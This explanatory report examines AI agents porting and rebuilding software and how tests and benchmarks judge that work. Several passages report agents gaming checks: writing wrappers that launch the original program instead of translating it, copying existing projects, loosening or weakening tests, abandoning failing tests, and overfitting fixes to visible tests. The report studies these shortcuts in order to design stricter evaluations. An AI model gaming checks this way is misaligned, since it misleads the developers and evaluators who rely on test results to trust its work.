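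Seven scenarios are very few for a program of that size, and they were probably typical uses. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often typical inputs fail to expose wrong code. The researchers took small programs that needed repair after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite, and built every possible repair from a fixed set of code fragments. Of the wrong repairs, 41% passed a check that used only typical inputs. When the researchers added one unusual input suggested by the update's release notes, only 6.5% passed. With three inputs written by a model that hadn't seen the repairs, 7% passed.

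The old program supplied the expected outputs, as in differential testing, so the model only had to choose inputs likely to expose errors. Krieger's overnight tests had the same advantage, but a model testing new software would also have to work out the expected outputs.

Krieger also ran the whole port three times, revising the instructions between runs, and kept only the third version. His port was a redesign, so he couldn't check the instructions by comparing a few translated files with the originals line by line. Few human teams could write a program three times to test a plan.

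AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), a summary of a talk by Krieger, reports that a weekend's work produced a working port by Monday. The four nights of tests would hardly fit into that weekend, so the reported time probably leaves out some of the checking. For programs with few tests, Krieger suggested that a porting agent could be guided by records like those from Instagram's tool MonkeyType, which logs the kinds of data that functions receive and return in live use.

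Checks that developers write themselves also need testing. Anthropic's guide recommends running them on the original program, which should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, which should fail. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which agents revived defunct software, reports 28 defects in the researchers' own checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

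A faulty check for a fluid simulation gave full marks to a 134-line program that did no simulation. The program calculated its answers from formulas in the specification and always set one diagnostic value to zero.

### A C compiler and the trouble with one giant task

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried something closer to writing a program from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust, with no internet access and no libraries except Rust's standard library. The project was still a reimplementation, because C has a written standard and the new compiler was meant to be compatible with GCC, a long-established open-source compiler.

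Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in an isolated container, with no agent coordinating the others. It chose a problem, claimed it by writing a small file to a shared folder, fixed it, merged the result and released the claim. A script then started a fresh session.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. He kept what they printed to a few lines, because long output uses up the model's limited context. A quick option ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different random sample for each agent. When new features began breaking old ones near the end, he added continuous integration.

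The work went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC as a reference compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only when Claude's compiler had compiled both, and finding those pairs took a further search.

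The standard and the final test were available from the start, but a kernel that didn't start gave the agents only one problem to work on, however many agents there were. Using GCC split that problem into many smaller ones that different agents could work on at the same time.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Time | 2 weeks |
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 |
| Input to the model | 2 billion tokens |
| Output from the model | 140 million tokens |
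| Cost | Just under $20,000 |
| Code | 100,000 lines |

That is about 20 cents a line, close to the figures for Bun and the Copilot runtime. The compiler can build a working Linux for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Claude's compiler still relies on GCC in places. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit in 32 KB. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 KB, so GCC compiles that stage instead. The demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because Claude's own were still buggy. Programs built with Claude's compiler run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems,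 but his fixes often broke something else.

### What 99% of the tests had missed

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who started the LLVM compiler project, calls the compiler a milestone but thinks several of its design choices were aimed at passing tests. He concludes that it would not generalize well beyond its test suite.

John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs for testing compilers. Regehr (2026) mentions a report that Claude's compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. The agents that wrote the compiler had worked on failures in the test suites and had never seen these programs.

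Regehr then ran YARPGen in a loop. He shrank each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, which also had GCC and LLVM for comparison. After 11 fixes, he found no mistranslations among about 200,000 new programs from each generator. With no failures in 200,000 random trials, the true failure rate is very likely below 3 in 200,000, or 0.0015%.

This is some evidence against Lattner's forecast. Regehr had thought it possible that the compiler was so specialized for its original tests that nobody could make it general, but 11 repairs were enough for the parts of C that his generators use. He expects more bugs in the rest of the language. The ones he found were basic mistakes with signed and unsigned numbers, the kind people make when they haven't read the C standard closely. A shortage of good test inputs had limited the agents more than a lack of ability, and Regehr could supply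 hundreds of thousands of inputs because he could check the results against reliable compilers.

Lattner also saw the designs of GCC and LLVM throughout the code and believes Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. The agents had no internet access, but they had learned from decades of compilers. Krieger's internal tool suggests that a model doesn't need to know a particular program in advance, but a compiler for an unfamiliar kind of language would be a harder test.

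### Forty-five minutes from someone who knew the program

Armin Ronacher's port of MiniJinja needed little human attention. MiniJinja is a template engine, a program that fills in the blanks in a prepared text such as a web page. Ronacher wrote it in Rust and had an agent port it to Go. According to *Porting MiniJinja to Go With an Agent*, he spent about 45 minutes actively working on the port and gave the agent 34 prompts. The agent worked for about ten hours, seven of them unattended, and the tokens cost $60.

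MiniJinja's tests are files that pair an input with the expected output, so they don't depend on Rust. The agent first wrote a Go program to read them and a list of failing tests to skip for now. It then added the missing features until the tests passed.

The project began as a port but became a reimplementation. The Rust version translates templates into bytecode, while the agent's Go version works directly from their syntax tree. Ronacher hadn't asked for the change but accepted it, because it suited Go better and the program was small enough to correct later.

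He did object to some of the agent's other choices. The agent had given up on every test in which the engine should reject a template, because Go's error messages couldn't match Rust's exactly. Ronacher told it to accept approximate matches instead. The agent also proposed changing how the engine escapes HTML. Escaping neutralizes characters that a browser would otherwise treat as code, and small errors in it can let an attacker run code on other people's pages.

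Ronacher recognized both changes at once because he had written the original MiniJinja. Someone who didn't know it might have accepted them, and the number of passing tests would still have looked fine. The 45 minutes therefore depended on years of his earlier work, which had produced both the tests and his knowledge of the program. Afterward, he thought a good test suite might be worth more than the code.

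### Airbnb and Asana: converting the tests themselves

Other companies have used models to replace the testing library Enzyme with React Testing Library. Both test parts of a React website, but Enzyme inspects a component's internals while React Testing Library examines the page a user would see, so the tests can't simply be converted word for word.

This kind of port is unusual because it changes the tests and leaves the website the same. Every converted test should therefore pass, but a test that checks nothing would pass too. Measuring coverage helps only a little, because it shows which lines a test ran, not whether the test checked the results. Airbnb reports that it kept its coverage and the original intent of the tests, but neither Airbnb nor Asana describes trying the new tests on a deliberately broken website.

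Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes how Airbnb converted nearly 3,500 test files in six weeks in 2024, a job estimated to take 1.5 years by hand. Each file went through the same steps in order: convert it, make its tests pass, then satisfy the style and type checkers. When a step failed, a script gave the model the latest version of the file and the errors, and tried again. The first full run completed 75% of the files in four hours.

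For the rest, the team repeatedly picked five to ten files with a common problem, improved the prompt or script, tested the change on those files and then reran everything that was still failing. After four days, the total had reached 97%. The prompts had grown to as many as 100,000 tokens and included up to 50 related files. Engineers finished the remaining files, just under 100, by hand in another week.

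Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) describes a much simpler setup, in which up to four Codex agents worked in different directories from a five-sentence prompt. The team also tried longer instructions, tracked tickets and extra sub-agents, nearly all of which made the results worse. The agents could copy good examples already in the code, but they also copied bad ones, and some recent internal documents still recommended Enzyme. People had to intervene more because of slow and unreliable tools than because of the model. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) adds that an engineer reviewed every proposed change.

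The advertised saving is less well supported than the result. Asana spent about $12,000 on models and infrastructure, which it compares with an estimate of five years and $6 million. When Gergely asked about the estimate, Asana said it had already converted about a quarter of its 4,000 or more files, starting with the easiest and the most frequently edited. The rest had low priority, and the company expected to finish them in five years. It calculated the $6 million by multiplying a generous estimate of the time per file by the number of files.

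At $300,000 per engineer per year, Asana's figure of $6 million buys 20 years of work, or about 13 hours for each of 3,000 files. Airbnb's estimate is about 50 minutes per file. Asana says its figure also covers better tests and other cleanup, but it is still 15 times Airbnb's per file for the same kind of conversion. At Airbnb's rate, Asana's files would have cost roughly $390,000. The agents and a week and a half of an engineer's time cost perhaps $21,000, so the saving is still very large, but about 18-fold instead of 500-fold.

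### The arithmetic of checking

A simple model shows how much depends on the checks. Let p be the chance that an attempt at one unit of work, such as a file, is right. Let d be the share of wrong attempts that the tests catch. If an attempt fails, the model starts again from scratch. An attempt can be accepted in two ways:

- It is right, with probability p.
- It is wrong and the tests miss it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d).

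The share of accepted units that are wrong is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − d) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Chance an attempt is right | No tests (d = 0) | d = 0.5 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 4.8% |
| p = 0.8 | 20% | 11% | 1.2% |
| p = 0.95 | 5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

A model that gets half its attempts right, with tests that catch 95% of the wrong ones (p = 0.5, d = 0.95), does about as well as a model that gets 95% right with no tests (p = 0.95, d = 0). Testing also adds few retries, with an average of 1.23 attempts per accepted unit at p = 0.8 and d = 0.95. However, about 12 units in a 1,000-unit port would still be wrong, so the finished program would need further checks.

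Chen and colleagues' results give realistic values for d. The tests caught 59% of wrong repairs with typical inputs and 93.5% with one well-chosen extra input. If p = 0.8, the first rate would leave 9.3% of accepted units wrong, and the second would leave 1.6%.

More retries make it more likely that some attempt passes the tests, but they don't improve these percentages. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general formula that also allows for tests that reject correct work. Under this formula, as the number of attempts grows, the chance of ending up with a right answer levels off at the share of accepted answers that are right.

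The simple formula assumes that the tests never reject correct work, that every unit is equally hard, and that each attempt is independent of the last. Airbnb's results show that the units were not equally hard. If each attempt at each file had a 20% chance of success, about one file in 70,000 would fail 50 times in a row. At Airbnb, nearly 100 of 3,500 files still failed, many of them after 50 to 100 retries. Iyengar gives a similar example, in which a small model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, the model should have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It solved only 61%, because it almost never succeeded on about a third of them.

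The error rate is much higher if p = 0.8 means that the model always gets 80% of the units right and always gets the other 20% wrong. With d = 0.95, each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of being accepted. With unlimited retries, every hard unit is eventually accepted with a wrong answer, so 20% of the accepted units are wrong instead of 1.2%. With a limit of ten attempts, about 9% of the accepted units are wrong, and the units that still fail go to a person. A team would benefit from limiting retries, as Airbnb did, and from checking units that passed on a late attempt most carefully.

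Agents also usually see which test failed and repair the code rather than starting over, so their attempts aren't independent. A good error message can raise p by pointing to the real mistake, but it can also lower d, because a change that satisfies the test may leave the mistake in place. If the earlier February function fails its test for the year 2000, an agent could add a special case for 2000 and pass, but the function would still be wrong for 2400.

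*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found this effect in attempts to fix reported bugs. The researchers let a model revise its code until it passed tests that a model had written. That produced 22 passing fixes, of which 14 failed the hidden tests. Hiding the model-written tests and telling the model only whether it had passed did not solve the problem. Tests written by a model are also more likely to be wrong than the suite a port inherits. Still, a team gets a less biased measure of d if it keeps some inputs away from its agents. Kling's web browsing and Regehr's random programs both provided such inputs.

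### Better models, or better tests and workflows?

Better models affect d as well as p, because their mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that as models improve, a larger share of their wrong answers passes the tests. In the part of Chen and colleagues' study where models wrote whole programs, 48% of GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs passed even with the extra input, compared with 11% for the weaker gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, so the 48% is based on a small number of programs.

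Stroebl and colleagues, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), found that code that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. The two findings are compatible because one is about the share of mistakes that the tests miss, and the other is about the share of accepted code that is wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 50% of the time and the tests catch 90% of its mistakes, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests catch only 50% of its mistakes. About 5% of the strong model's accepted code is wrong, compared with about 9% of the weak model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes to begin with.

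Separating the effect of the model from that of the workflow would require attempting the same job several times and changing one thing each time. Carlini came closest, having used the C compiler as a test for the whole Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that built Linux. This is good evidence that the model mattered, though Carlini doesn't say whether the earlier models had the same team of agents and tests, and even Opus 4.6 was stuck on the Linux kernel until he changed the workflow.

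The other repeated attempts are less useful. Ronacher had tried to port MiniJinja the summer before but gave up because it was too much work for the time he had, and he doesn't describe what went wrong. Cloudflare had also tried to reimplement Next.js once before. Faulkner credits better models for the later success, but he gives no details of the first attempt, not even whether it used a model.

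Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* describes a project to convert tests from Enzyme that was nearly finished in May 2024. Claude 2.1 alone converted 40 to 60% of the test code successfully. When Slack's engineers also gave it a partial conversion made by fixed rules and a copy of the page that each test produced, the rate rose to 80% on nine selected files. On a larger set, only about 500 of 2,300 converted test cases passed.

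Airbnb's rise from 75% to 97% in four days must also have come almost entirely from better prompts and scripts, since the models can hardly have improved much in that time. By 2026, Asana could finish the job with a five-sentence prompt and found that elaborate setups hindered the work. That suggests the models had improved, but Asana had also spent part of the meantime improving its test helpers and examples.

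Agents make the distinction even less clear because they come with much of the workflow that Slack had to build. Slack's engineers wrote code to collect the pages, run the tests and return the errors to the model, while Asana's agents could read the surrounding files and run the tests themselves.

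## How well do models translate whole programs in controlled tests?

Airbnb, Anthropic and the other companies chose which projects to write about and graded their own work. In a benchmark, the tasks are fixed in advance, every model gets the same instructions and limits, and failures are counted along with successes. The results are also graded with tests that the agent can't change. But the agents usually work alone, with nobody like Sumner to notice bad code and rewrite the instructions halfway through.

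### From hand-written rules to agents

The first automatic translators followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. One of them, C2Rust, translates C into Rust and has more than 100,000 lines of code, according to *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026). Translating between every pair of six languages, in both directions, would require 30 such translators, which could take three million lines. Translating by hand was also expensive. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and more than $750 million moving its platform from COBOL to Java.

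In 2020, researchers at Facebook trained TransCoder to translate between C++, Java and Python without showing it the same program in two languages. They used back-translation, in which the model translates code into another language and then learns to recover the original from that translation. They tested it on single functions, which are far easier to translate than a project whose files depend on one another. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models struggled to translate whole projects, though that study's researchers had checked only a few projects, by hand.

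Agents have since made larger tests practical because they open files as needed, so a project no longer has to fit into one prompt.

Researchers still use short samples to test models small enough to run on a company's own machines. Kowalczuk and colleagues collected 67,071 translations from eight such models, in 12 language pairs. Codestral, a model trained for programming in many languages, got most of its translations right, while most general-purpose models had trouble with the syntax of the target language. Letting the models try once more, with the error messages in the prompt, improved accuracy significantly. The models also mixed explanations into their answers, and a better method of extracting the code changed the measured accuracy of the same translations by about 53% on average. A low score in an older study may therefore partly reflect how its researchers extracted the code.

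### How much does size matter?

Li and colleagues at Modelcode AI had agents translate 21 open-source programs of between 14 and 211,000 lines. They chose only programs that people use through a command line or a web interface, so that they could run the same test on a C++ original and its Rust translation. They took 11,616 tests from the projects' own suites, leaving out any that depended on the internals of the old code, and confirmed that the originals passed all of them. The agents had the source code but never saw the tests.

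The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each worked once in its maker's own agent program (Claude Code or Codex) and once in OpenCode. These are the averages over all four combinations:

| Size of the original | Projects | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 6 | 66.9% |
| About 50,000 lines or more | 12 | 15.3% |

Small, separate mistakes adding up can't explain this drop. Suppose each feature of a program has a 95% chance of being right, whatever the program's size. A program with 10 features would then be entirely right about 60% of the time, and one with 200 features almost never, but both would still pass about 95% of their tests on average. Something else must have lowered the average for the large programs.

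A single mistake sometimes caused many failures. One translation of tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, failed 96% of its tests because its counts were off by one. But tokei has only about 10,000 lines, and on the large programs the agents consistently stopped too early. Taskwarrior, a to-do list program, has more than 52 commands, and the agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of them. Codex turned the 122,000 lines of Hugo, a website generator, into 1,059 lines of Rust. The four combinations averaged 16 to 39 minutes per program, although each attempt could have lasted four hours.

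During the Bun port, the models could see how much work was left from 16,000 compiler errors and then from 972 failing test files. Li and colleagues' agents had no such list. At least 95% of their translations compiled, but a program can compile even if it lacks 40 commands. The agents could have run the original program and compared outputs, but they had to think of doing so themselves. The 15% result therefore reflects both their tendency to stop early and their ability to translate. A script like Carlini's, which starts a new session whenever one ends, might have raised it considerably.

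Li and colleagues also blame failures on gaps in specialist knowledge. Qalculate, a calculator with 211,000 lines of code, needs an engine for symbolic mathematics, but no agent implemented more than basic arithmetic. The best attempt passed 19.5% of the tests. Li and colleagues call such programs a hard ceiling for current agents, but they tried only two models, both from late 2025 and older than the one that ported Bun.

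Their explanation for the failures on gitleaks, a tool that searches code for passwords, looks weaker. They attribute these failures to differences in how text patterns work in Go and Rust, which they describe as a genuine barrier to translation. Both GPT-5.2 attempts passed under 6% of the tests, but both Claude attempts passed more than 91%, so a model could get past the barrier.

The choice of agent program also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 passed 43.0% of the tests in OpenCode and 30.4% in Codex, while Opus 4.5 passed 42.0% in OpenCode and 48.2% in Claude Code. But each combination of model and agent had only one attempt at each of the 21 programs, so completely failing one program instead of completely passing it lowers the average by almost five points. GPT-5.2 in Codex scored zero on a 762-line task manager, for example, while the other three combinations scored 100%.

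### Nearly right and completely right

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents finish a migration completely, since a port with a 99% pass rate can still be unfinished. The results, published in August, cover eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 migrations of open-source projects. Seven of the migrations changed the language, and the others changed the framework, the platform or the build tools. The agents had between 6 and 30 hours per project and no internet access.

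A migration had to pass three stages. First, a model read the old and new code to check that the new code had really replaced the old. Next, fixed checks compared the program's behaviour with recordings of the original. The 20 projects had 130,118 of these checks in total, and a single failure ended the attempt. Finally, six agents had an hour each to find a difference that the fixed checks had missed. A difference counted only if it came with a runnable test that the original passed and the new version failed.

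| | All migrations | Changes of language |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 520 | 182 |
| Really replaced the old code | 340 | 100 |
| Also passed every fixed check | 88 | 12 |
| Also survived all six agents | 28 | 4 |

Opus 5 did best, with 5 successes in 20 attempts at its second-highest effort setting. No model completed 13 of the 20 migrations.

These results look much worse than the companies' accounts, but the standard is far stricter. Bun's port, with its 19 known regressions, would very likely have failed at the third stage. Among the 340 real migrations, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks. Across all 520 attempts, 18 failed exactly one check. For example, four models moved a website from the framework Vue to React and passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. The original site sent visitors from the address `/` to `/#/`, and the new versions didn't. Hong and colleagues argue that this would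 break people's bookmarks and shared links, so it should count. But a team that could see the failing check would probably fix it in minutes, so a score of zero makes these attempts look further from finished than they were.

Budgets were also much smaller in the tests than in Bun's port. The best Opus 5 setting cost about $75 per migration. At Bun's 31 cents a line, the largest language change in the tests (39,800 lines) would have cost about $12,000, which would pay for a lot of review and repair.

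The third stage shows how much a large set of tests can miss. Of the 88 migrations that passed every fixed check, 60 failed when an agent searched for differences from the original program, and the agent took a median of 17 minutes to find one. One difference involved an input that a test author is unlikely to think of. The original go-yaml, a library for reading settings files, accepts a comma as the decimal mark in a time because Go's own time functions do, but one Zig version treated such a time as ordinary text.

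These figures fit the earlier formula for accepted mistakes. Of the 340 real migrations, 312 were wrong somewhere, and the fixed checks caught 252 of them, or 81%. That is a respectable rate. But only 28 of the 340, about 8%, were right to begin with, so most of what passed was still wrong:

60 / (60 + 28) ≈ 68%

The true share may be higher, since the six agents could have missed differences too. The migrating agents had the original program and could have run the same comparisons before they finished. A team could therefore move the third stage into the loop, so that the agents can repair each difference.

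### Passing without translating

A model can pass a benchmark's tests without translating the program. In an early trial of Li and colleagues' benchmark, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests on ten programs but had translated only three of them. For five others it had written a wrapper that launched the original, and for the remaining two it had used an existing library or copied an existing project. The researchers then banned these shortcuts in the instructions, and the table shows scores from after the ban.

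Hong and colleagues' first stage has the same purpose. It rejected 30 attempts that passed every fixed check without a real migration. Five of these, which were meant to move cmark, a C program for formatting text, to Rust, are harder to judge than a wrapper. The agents had copied the program's control flow statement by statement, along with its manual memory management. The judging model rejected the results because they lacked the memory safety that was the purpose of the move.

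Sumner took much the same approach with Bun, and the port might also have failed that criterion because of its 13,000 `unsafe` blocks. He planned to clean up the code later, but a benchmark that grades the code as soon as the port is finished can't account for later cleanup. Whether a faithful copy counts as a migration depends on what the code's owner wants from the new language.

A model judged the attempts, so Hong and colleagues asked two outside researchers to judge 156 of them without seeing its verdicts. The researchers agreed with the model on 140. On 14 of the other 16, the model was stricter, so the scores are more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

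### Does it help to divide the work?

Ibrahimzada and colleagues' system, ReCodeAgent, splits a translation among four agents. The first studies the project and looks for equivalent libraries in the new language. The second writes a plan and an empty skeleton of the new program. The third translates the code and its tests. The fourth runs the tests, writes more for functions they don't reach, and reports failures to the translator. The translator and the tester are separate because an agent that does both may weaken a test instead of repairing the code, as happened with some of the tests for Anthropic's API.

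The researchers tested the system on 118 real projects, translating C to Rust, Go to Rust, Java to Python and Python to JavaScript. On average, 99.4% of the code compiled and 86.5% of the tests passed, and each project took 57 minutes and cost $15.30. The projects total more than 230,000 lines but average only 1,975. The high pass rate is therefore evidence about small projects, on which Li and colleagues' agents also did well.

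To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers took them away:

| Version | Drop in tests passed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Without the agent that studies the project | 22.7 |
| Without the planning agent | 25.3 |
| Without the testing agent | 30.3 |
| First baseline agent instead | 61.2 |
| Second baseline agent instead | 62.4 |

The paper's summary attributes an average drop of 40.4% to using a single agent, but that number is the mean of all five rows, and the first three rows still used several agents. The drop for the baseline agents was over 60 points. Part of that drop may be due to the special tools the four agents had for looking up where a project defines and uses each function. The first three rows are better evidence that dividing the work helps, and the largest of those losses came from removing the tester.

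When Asana converted its tests, by contrast, it found that extra sub-agents made the results worse. But its agents could copy from finished conversions in the same codebase, and every file needed roughly the same changes. A planner is more useful when someone must first decide how to structure the new program.

### Rebuilding a program without its source

A translator can read every rule in the old code, including rules that no test covers, while someone who has only the running program must discover them by trying inputs. The source of the February function, for example, shows the rule about centuries, but someone who tried only the years from 2001 to 2099 would conclude that February has 29 days every fourth year. Someone rebuilding a program must also design its structure, with no old code to follow.

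The research group Epoch AI and METR, which evaluates AI systems, built a benchmark for this task called *MirrorCode*. It covers 25 command-line programs, including compression tools, interpreters and biology software. The agent gets the documentation and some of the tests. It can run the original program any number of times, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. The new program must print exactly what the original prints, and an attempt counts as a solution only if it passes every test.

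In June, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. According to the benchmark's paper, quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt, and four more had an attempt that scored above 99%.

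The best-known example is gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks a person without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Even the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, a rare case involving dates, so strictly speaking no model solved gotree. Epoch AI still describes the program as rebuilt, which is fair. Counting nearly complete rebuilds as successes may also explain why accounts of the largest programs disagree. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks, while the paper, as Clark quotes it, counts Apple's configuration language pkl (61,000 lines) among the successes.

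Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty here. The program `qsv_select` has 87,000 lines by the benchmark's count, but it only selects and reorders the columns of a table. The models had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and they also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. Li and colleagues' agents were also weak at mathematics and code formatting, even though they could read the source code.

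*ProgramBench* (2026) sets the same kind of task with very different results. Meta released it in May with 200 programs. According to daily.dev's *ProgramBench*, a summary of the paper, none of the first nine models fully rebuilt any program, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of them. By 11 May, GPT-5.5 led the ranking. It had completed 0.5% of the tasks, which is one program, and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5%, or 27 programs. The same model solved 44% of the tasks in Epoch AI's benchmark. The main differences are these:

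| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25, from small utilities to interpreters | 200, from small utilities to FFmpeg, SQLite and PHP |
| Scoring tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit for each attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| GPT-5.5, all tests passed | 44% | 0.5% |

With so many differences, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the successful work on gotree took 14 hours, so a six-hour limit would have stopped it less than halfway through. An agent can also learn from the visible tests which features matter. FFmpeg, which converts video and sound, has very many options, and an agent with only the documentation has to guess which ones the graders will try. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* reports that four leading agents used between 23 and 34% of their actions to run the original program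 and see what it did.

Flaws in the benchmark may also have caused some of the failures. Vetto released a revised set of 50 tasks with more safeguards against duplicated tests, faulty environments and unfair requirements.

Opus 4.7 perfectly rebuilt more than half of its programs without their source code, while Opus 4.5 had the source and passed fewer than half of Li and colleagues' tests. These results suggest that time and test feedback can make up for a good deal of missing source. They don't show that source code is useless, because Opus 4.7 is a newer model and worked on different programs.

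None of these scores is for Claude Fable 5, the model that ported Bun. Fable refuses some questions, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI had an older model, Opus 4.8, answer those instead. When the company counted refusals as failures, Fable's overall score hardly changed, but its score on one set of science questions fell from 93% to 56%. If a benchmark allows such substitutions, a score reported for one model may include another model's answers.

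### What hidden tests catch

An agent that can see every test can pass by storing the expected answers in a table instead of writing the program. Epoch AI hides 34% of its tests on average, so an agent that memorized all the visible answers would pass about 66% of them overall but not solve any task. Epoch AI also scores submissions on a separate machine without the original program, so a wrapper that calls the original would fail.

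Agents that aren't cheating can also produce programs that pass the visible tests but don't fully work. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) had agents rebuild common command-line tools without being able to run or read the originals. In their version of `less`, which displays long texts one screen at a time, 11 options did nothing because the program recognized and stored them but never used them. The problem went unnoticed through four rounds of review and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests the agents wrote checked only that the program accepted an option.

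Such tests are as weak as the loosened ones in Anthropic's port. Hiding them from the agent would not have helped, because a program that ignores the option passes them anyway. Epoch AI's tests compare the program's exact output with the original's, so they fail whenever an ignored option should have changed the output. A benchmark therefore needs tests that are both hidden and strict.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

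Nearly all the programs in these benchmarks are open source, so the models were probably trained on their code. A model that has memorized a program can reproduce parts of it, and its score then overstates how well it would translate a program that wasn't in its training data.

Let m be the share of tasks that a model solves from memory, and g its success rate on the rest. The benchmark reports

score = m + (1 − m)g

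If Opus 4.7 had memorized a fifth of the test programs (an invented figure) and translated all of those correctly, its 56% score would mean it succeeded on 45% of the rest. That would still be impressive, but 45% would be the better planning figure for a company with an unfamiliar program.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorized them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results, though it may have contributed. It also keeps three of the 25 programs private so that later models can't train on the benchmark's versions of them. Three programs are too few for a precise comparison, since each one changes the private score by 33 percentage points.

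Epoch AI's current ranking asks for most programs in both Go and Ada. Far less public code exists in Ada, so a model is less likely to recall a finished version. But the model may also be worse at writing Ada, so a lower score in Ada would not prove that it relied on memory in Go.

A more awkward problem with Li and colleagues' benchmark is that one of its tasks already has a public solution. The task is to translate jq, a data-processing tool, from C to Go, and gojq is a complete Go version. The instructions forbade copying existing implementations, but a model could still draw on gojq if it had seen the code in training. Claude passed about half of the tests on this task and GPT-5.2 passed under 5%, so a public solution was not enough for every model to do well. We can't tell from the scores whether it helped Claude.

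Vetto suggests that exposure to a program's source code in training helps less than people fear. It cites the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other. Similarly, a model may have been trained on a program's source and still be unable to reproduce it from the program's behaviour. This is only an analogy, though, and documentation that names the program may be enough to prompt recall.

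Models can also memorize tests. Li and colleagues hid their tests during the work, but the tests came from public projects, so a model might have seen the expected answers in training. In the last stage of Hong and colleagues' benchmark, the six agents write their tests only after the migration is finished, so those tests can't be in any model's training data, though the program they test could still be.

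A model's memory of the program helps with some ports, as it did with vinext. A bank moving its private COBOL system to Java would get no such help, so the benchmark scores probably overstate how well a model would translate that system.

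## What can be wrong with a port that passes its tests?

People rarely check a compiler's output because compilers are designed to preserve a program's meaning. Language models don't guarantee this, as Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) explains, so a team has to judge a model's port mostly by its tests. A port can pass them all and still be slow, be too hard to maintain, or behave differently from the original in cases the tests don't cover. The model may also have cheated to pass the tests.

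### Right answers, too slowly

Most tests compare answers and allow plenty of time, so a slow port can pass them. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how fast translated programs run, reports that correctness is a poor guide to speed. The open model that got the fewest translations right wrote the most efficient code when it got them right. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones, and extra reasoning didn't reliably help. The models tested included Claude 4, which is now old, so newer ones may do better.

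Some of the slow translations used an unsuitable type. For example, one turned a C++ `long`, a whole number that the processor handles directly, into a Java `BigInteger`, which can hold a number of any length but takes more time and memory. Others used a worse algorithm than the original, and small tests are bad at exposing that. Suppose a program looks up a customer by number. With a sorted index it can halve the remaining list at each step, while a careless port might read through the customers one by one:

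| Customers | Steps with the index | Average steps one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 5,000 |
| 10 million | 24 | 5 million |

A test with 100 customers finishes instantly either way. With 10 million, the port takes about 200,000 times as many steps as the original.

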